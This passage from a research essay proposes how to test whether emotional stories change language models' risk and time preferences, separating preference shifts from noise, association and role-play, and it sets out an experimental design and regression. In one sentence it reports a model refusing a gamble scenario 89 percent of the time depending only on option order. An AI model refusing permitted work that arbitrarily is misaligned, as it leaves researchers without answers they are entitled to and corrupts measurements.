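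Using many stories reduces the influence of accidental differences, but not of features that most frightening stories share, like short sentences and a setting at night. To control for these, a researcher needs dull stories with the same features. For example, a dull story could describe a woman counting stock alone in a warehouse at night, with the same clipped style, length and place in the prompt as the frightening story. If the dull story shifts the model's choice as much as the frightening story about footsteps does, fear isn't needed to explain either shift.

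Most of the human experiments, apart from the one in Uganda, would do poorly by this standard. In the Ethiopian experiment, the set questions and the small talk differed in form as well as in emotion.

### Could association be the emotion?

One objection to treating association as a rival explanation to emotion is that the two may be the same thing in a language model. A model learned whatever fear it has from text in which people in danger behave cautiously. If its fear is just that learned link between frightening text and cautious behaviour, an experiment that removes every association also removes the emotion, and no model could show an effect of emotion beyond association. In people too, a sad mood tends to bring sad memories to mind, and nobody concludes from this that the sadness isn't real.

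Some associations are far more general than others. A link between stories about stairs and locked doors is specific to stairs. Fear is a useful explanation only if very different stories can set it off and it then affects very different choices.

There is some evidence that models have internal features of this kind. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), researchers wrote inputs without emotion words and guided a model to express different emotions in response. They reasoned that differences in its internal activity could not come from the content of the input. They traced the emotional expression to particular groups of components and could control the emotion in the model's writing by adjusting them. They conclude that emotional expression involves more than words that often occur together. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the association account, but it concerns how the model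 writes, and a model can express anger without changing its choices about money.

Both sides could accept a test that subtracts a fear vector while the model makes its choice, provided that the vector came from quite different stories, about dogs, storms and surgery. If the footsteps story then no longer affects the choice, its effect must have depended on something it shares with those stories, which could reasonably be called both fear and an association. If the effect remains, a narrower link between the footsteps story and this choice becomes more likely.

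This test is less useful for ruling out compliance. A model working out how a frightened person would behave presumably needs some representation of fear, so subtracting the vector might remove the role-play along with any real effect. Qwen3-4B's refusal of every gamble could pass the test and still be role-play, which is the most natural reading of its transcripts. The older GPT models' response to pictures is more likely to be an emotional effect, because the prompt didn't ask them to play a role. Nobody has yet checked whether a general representation of emotion produced that response.

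## Separating a changed preference from noise, and a design for the test

The emotion in a story may change a model's answers by making its choices less consistent, without changing its preference. The fourth premise of the inference is that this hasn't happened, and a researcher can't test that premise with a single question about money.

### How noise imitates a shift

Suppose a model chooses between a gamble and a sure payment. Let *D* be the gamble's advantage in dollars by the model's own valuation, so that *D* is negative when it values the sure payment more. A common assumption is that

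P(gamble) = 1/(1 + e^(−sD))

where *s* is sensitivity, or how closely choices follow valuations. A model with a very high *s* almost always picks the option it values more, and a model with an *s* of zero picks at random.

If *D* is −2 and *s* is 1, the model gambles 12 percent of the time. If a frightening story halves *s*, the model gambles 27 percent of the time, even though it values both options as before. A researcher who asked only this question would report that fear had more than doubled the model's appetite for risk. If *D* were +2, the same change in *s* would lower risky choices from 88 to 73 percent, and the researcher would report that fear had reduced the model's appetite for risk.

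Compare this with a story that really does make gambles more attractive, by one dollar, and leaves *s* at 1.

| | Gamble worth 2 dollars less | Gamble worth 2 dollars more |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 12% | 88% |
| Story halves sensitivity | 27% | 73% |
| Story makes gambles worth 1 dollar more | 27% | 95% |

The two stories have the same effect in the first column and differ only in the second, so the experiment needs questions on both sides of the point where the model is indifferent.

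Sensitivity also varies widely between models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations (how much the return varies). They estimated risk aversion and sensitivity separately, and found that risk aversion differed by a factor of nearly four across the models and sensitivity by a factor of nearly forty, from 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 in Gemma 4 31B.

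Suppose the models choose between an investment with a 5 percent return and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a 12 percent return and a standard deviation of 20. The estimates imply that Llama picks the riskier one 53 percent of the time and Gemma more than 99.9 percent. Most of this gap comes from the difference in sensitivity, not risk aversion. If Llama had Gemma's risk aversion but kept its own sensitivity, it would still pick the riskier investment only 55 percent of the time.

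Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a third investment that was worse than the original two could change how strongly a model favoured one of them, while its rankings stayed fairly stable. If an irrelevant option can have this effect, an irrelevant story probably can too.

Estimating risk aversion and noise together requires some care in choosing the formula for value. Tak and colleagues used *x*^ρ, a standard choice in economics. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that with formulas of this type, the more risk-averse of two people will sometimes appear to take more risk, even if the researcher allows each person a different amount of noise. In their example, Anne is more risk averse and less noisy than Bob. She chooses a sure 8 dollars over an even chance of 4 or 12 in 60 percent of cases, and Bob does so in 57 percent. When all the amounts triple, the same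 estimates predict 62 percent for Anne and 65 percent for Bob.

A researcher comparing one model with and without a story could run into the same problem, and the answer would depend on the stakes. It is safer to compare the sure amount at which the model picks each option half the time. In all the noise models that Sung and Wincelberg consider, people choose the option they value more highly more than half the time, so the two options are valued equally at that amount.

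The halfway point can still mislead if the noise favours one option. Suppose a story makes a model answer "the sure payment" automatically in a fifth of runs. With an *s* of 1, the halfway point moves by about 50 cents, though the model's valuations haven't changed. Questions with an obviously better option can reveal this, because the automatic answers will appear there too.

### When every answer is the same

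When told to be afraid, Qwen3-4B rejected every coin flip. It never switched from rejecting to accepting, so Tak and colleagues could not estimate how heavily it weighed losses. The most favourable bet offered a gain of 14 dollars or a loss of 5, a ratio of 2.8, and any loss weight above 2.8 would explain the refusals equally well. They call the parameter unidentifiable and, for plotting, used a weight 5 percent above the highest ratio the model had rejected, or about 2.9. If their largest prize had been 10 dollars, the same method would have given 2.1.

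If a model rejects every bet, we also can't tell how sensitive it is to the amounts. It may weigh them carefully but be extremely loss-averse, or it may ignore them and always decline. A bet that could win 1,000 dollars or lose 5 could separate these cases, as could a coin flip that pays either 5 or 14 dollars with no possible loss. A model that declines even the coin flip is following a rule about gambles, regardless of how the story affected its caution.

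The newest models have the opposite problem. They switch so sharply that a list with coarse steps can miss a change in preference. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-5.6 Sol switched cleanly between 9 and 10, so its halfway point could be anywhere in that gap, and the 95 percent interval ran from 9.02 to 9.98. A story that moved the point from 9.1 to 9.9 would not have changed any answers. Noise is hardly a concern for a model like this, but the list needs much finer steps around the switch.

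Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how far irrelevant changes moved the halfway point in four current models. They reworded the prompt in 37 ways and separately added 31 sentences, including one that told the model a financial adviser would review its answer. After they excluded the most extreme fifth of the results, the added sentences moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by almost nothing and Claude Opus 5 by 0.9 tokens. The paper calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but a larger number here means less stability. If a frightening story moved Claude Opus 5 by half a token, that shift would therefore be smaller than one an irrelevant sentence, such as the remark about an adviser, can cause.

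### What counts as one observation

Suppose a researcher runs 20 frightening stories 500 times each and collects 10,000 answers. Answers to the same story, like repeated choices by one student, provide less information than the same number of independent answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction for this to model evaluations. The correction divides the total number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of answers per story and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same story.

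With an *r* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. More runs on the same 20 stories would hardly help, because at this correlation they can never provide more information than 200 independent answers. Spreading the 10,000 runs over 200 stories would raise the equivalent number of independent answers to about 1,700.

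If the model gambles about half the time overall, even a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same story means that the true rate varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Measured correlations can be higher. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Gemini models, the correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, so 8,830 responses held about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the same estimate twice and found a correlation of 0.97, so the two answers held about as much information as 1.015 independent ones.

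Pairing each frightening story with a closely matched neutral one reduces noise, because whatever the two share cancels out when the researcher compares them. The effect still varies from pair to pair, and only adding more pairs can average out that variation.

The analysis should then treat each pair as one unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to do this with clustered standard errors, which get larger as the answers within a cluster become more alike. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this strictly, putting a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them in a single cluster, so ten rewrites of the story about footsteps on the stairs would all belong to one cluster.

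The wordings of the money question are also only a sample of the possible wordings. If several stories share a wording, the standard errors should allow for clustering by both story and wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) did something similar with 116 survey questions and 2,700 invented biographies. Its large effects remained significant after this correction, but several small ones did not.

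A claim about language models in general likewise treats the tested models as a sample, usually a small one. According to *GYROval* (2026), the usual minimum for clustered standard errors is about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Several of the models will probably come from the same company, which makes the sample effectively smaller. It is more honest to report a separate result for each model, with its version and reasoning setting, and to claim nothing about untested models.

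### A proposed experiment

None of the experiments on models described so far deals with all of these problems. The design proposed below borrows from those experiments.

The researcher first screens each model by asking it the money questions with no story, to check that its answers are consistent enough to count as a preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues reversed the order of the options, replaced the labels *a* and *b* with *x* and *y*, and tried eight framings of the same choice. Some models' share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points between framings, which would hide most priming effects. The screening has to come before the priming test, because dropping a model based on its answers after a story would bias the result.

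The test should also treat the refusal rate as a separate outcome, because if a frightening story makes a model refuse more, the remaining answers are no longer comparable. Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so often. In a scenario about an AI's autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first.

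The models that pass screening may be the ones least likely to respond to a story. Mikaelson and colleagues examined written reasoning that ended in the choice with the higher expected value. The share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent in GPT-4o to 93 percent in GPT-5.6. A bare lottery may not reveal an effect in such a model, so the researcher should add a realistic decision with the same numbers, such as investing a client's savings. An investment scenario was the only one that made GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro more cautious than the numbers alone did.

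The researcher writes 50 pairs of events before testing any of them. Each pair consists of an upsetting event and a neutral twin that matches it in length, style and, as far as possible, facts. In some of the upsetting events, a user angrily rejects the model's correct answers. In others, the model reads about something upsetting that happened to a stranger. A random draw decides whether a conversation contains the upsetting event, its twin, or neither.

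Unrelated work, such as questions about a railway timetable, then separates the event from the money question. This work is 100, 1,000 or 10,000 words long, again chosen at random. If an upsetting event affects the answer only when it is close to the money question, the effect should shrink as the unrelated work gets longer.

Half the conversations then include a recall question, which asks whether anything unpleasant happened earlier and, if so, what. The other half include an equally long question about the timetable. Like the violence questions in Ethiopia, the recall question makes sense to a subject with nothing to report. Ho and colleagues suggest removing or weakening emotional material partway through an experiment. Here the researcher could delete the event from some conversations but keep the model's description of it, to find out which of the two affects the choice.

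**The choice.** Each conversation ends with a single row of a price list. The model never sees the whole list, so it can't drift towards the middle, as Vieider suspected respondents did in the Afghan data. Every condition uses the same format, because Claude Opus 5's halfway point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately.

For risk, the model chooses between a sure sum and an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing. Ten of the twelve rows cluster around the halfway point found in screening, and the other two have an obviously better option. Half the runs reverse the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster show how to remove a constant bias towards one position when the model's probabilities are available. Suppose the log-odds of choosing whichever option is listed first are 3 in the original order and −1 in the reversed order. The preference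 is half the difference, 2, and the bias is the remaining 1.

The researcher should repeat the list with much larger sums. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when a gamble was worth 10 dollars on average, but gave up about 8 percent of the expected value to avoid one worth 10 million dollars. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 percent at the smaller amount and about 24 percent at the larger. The prompt stated the expected value each time, so these models were doing more than arithmetic.

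To measure time preference, the model chooses between 100 dollars today and a larger sum in a year. The larger sum varies in steps of 50 cents near the amount at which the model picks each option half the time. Because the delay is a year, each step changes the implied annual rate by only half a percentage point. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* uses one-cent steps with much smaller sums and shorter delays, so taking 19 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks implies an annual rate of roughly 140 percent. A second list delays both payments by six months, to test whether sadness affects only choices that include an immediate payment.

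The money should go to someone with no connection to the event, and always to the same person, because the model's choices may depend on who receives it. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3's halfway point was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human.

Just before the money question, the researcher copies the conversation, which is impossible with a human subject. One copy gets the money question. The other is used to check the model's emotion, either by asking about it or, if the weights are public, by measuring the model's internal activity. Using separate copies keeps the two measurements from affecting each other. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* found that leaving earlier ratings in the context changed the later ones.

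Researchers can check the analysis by deliberately producing noise and preference changes in a model. If the model answers with a single token, doubling the temperature halves its sensitivity without changing its preference, so an analysis that shows a changed risk attitude in that case is faulty. To test for preference changes, the analysis can be run on the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Buchanan and Foster trained to have different levels of risk aversion, which it should distinguish.

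The design requires 14,400 conversations for each model and list (50 pairs × 2 versions × 2 questions × 3 distances × 12 rows × 2 orders), not counting those with no event. Each conversation yields one answer. If the effect on the halfway point varies between pairs with a standard deviation of one dollar, the standard error will be at least 14 cents. The experiment would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 40 cents.

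Before the first run with a story, the researcher should publish the stories, the main emotion and the predicted direction of its effect, the rules for excluding answers, and the smallest shift that would matter. For Claude Opus 5, that smallest shift should be larger than the shifts that irrelevant sentences produce.

### The regression

The analysis fits these equations to each model separately:

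P(gamble) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − c)))

c = c₀ + βT + θV + φ(T × V)

ln s = a₀ + a₁T + a₂V + a₃(T × V)

*x* is the amount by which the gamble's average payoff exceeds the sure sum, and *c* is the premium at which the model is equally likely to choose either. The gamble's advantage *D* from the earlier example is therefore *x* − *c*. *T* is 1 if the model was asked the recall question, and *V* is 1 if the event was upsetting and 0 if it was the neutral twin. A positive effect on *c* means more caution. The logarithm is used only to keep *s* above zero.

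The second equation has the same form as the one Anderberg and colleagues used in Ethiopia. The effect of the recall question is β after a neutral event and β + φ after an upsetting one, and θ is the effect of an upsetting event without the recall question. The full version adds terms for distance, option order and automatic answers, and lets the effects differ between pairs. For the time list, *x* is the extra money offered for waiting and *c* is the extra money the model requires to wait.

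An ordinary logistic regression with a term for the story would not separate the required premium c from the sensitivity s, because its intercept is −s × c. If a model requires a premium of 2 dollars and a story halves its sensitivity from 1 to 0.5, the intercept goes from −2 to −1. That looks like a greater willingness to gamble, though the model still requires 2 dollars. Tak and colleagues fitted curves with a slope and an intercept, so the quantity to compare in their results is the intercept divided by the slope, with the sign reversed.

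### What each result would support

| Pattern | What it would support |
|---|---|
| *s* falls and *c* stays the same | The text makes choices noisier without changing the preference |
| *c* shifts equally after upsetting events and their neutral twins, compared with no event | Length, style or subject matter explains the shift |
| The recall question shifts *c* equally after upsetting and neutral events (β, no φ) | The wording of the question matters, perhaps as a hint about the experiment |
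| An upsetting event shifts *c* equally with or without the recall question (θ, no φ) | Emotional text in the context affects the preference and needs no reminder |
| The recall question shifts *c* only after an upsetting event (φ, no β) | The pattern of recall priming in people, with an effect only under exposure |
| The model gives the same answer on every row | It may be following a rule, and the size of any shift is unknown |
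| No shift in *c*, with a narrow interval | Any average effect on this model, in this task, is too small to matter |

A model could combine these patterns. An upsetting event might both raise *c* and lower *s*, which would be a real change in preference plus some added noise.

The fifth row is the closest match to the experiments in Ethiopia and Afghanistan, but it would need a further test. A model answering the recall question writes a description of the event right before it chooses, so the reminder might work only by moving upsetting text closer to the money question. To check this, the researcher can paste the same description into conversations in which the event never happened, as a passage about someone else's conversation. If *c* shifts just as much there, the apparent recall effect is ordinary in-context priming and doesn't depend on the model having been through the event.

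Claude Opus 5 would be a good model to start with because it is somewhat risk averse and responds to context, so a story could change its choices. But it also responds to irrelevant sentences, so the neutral twins will have to match the emotional stories very closely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most likely result on the lotteries is the one in the last row of the table.
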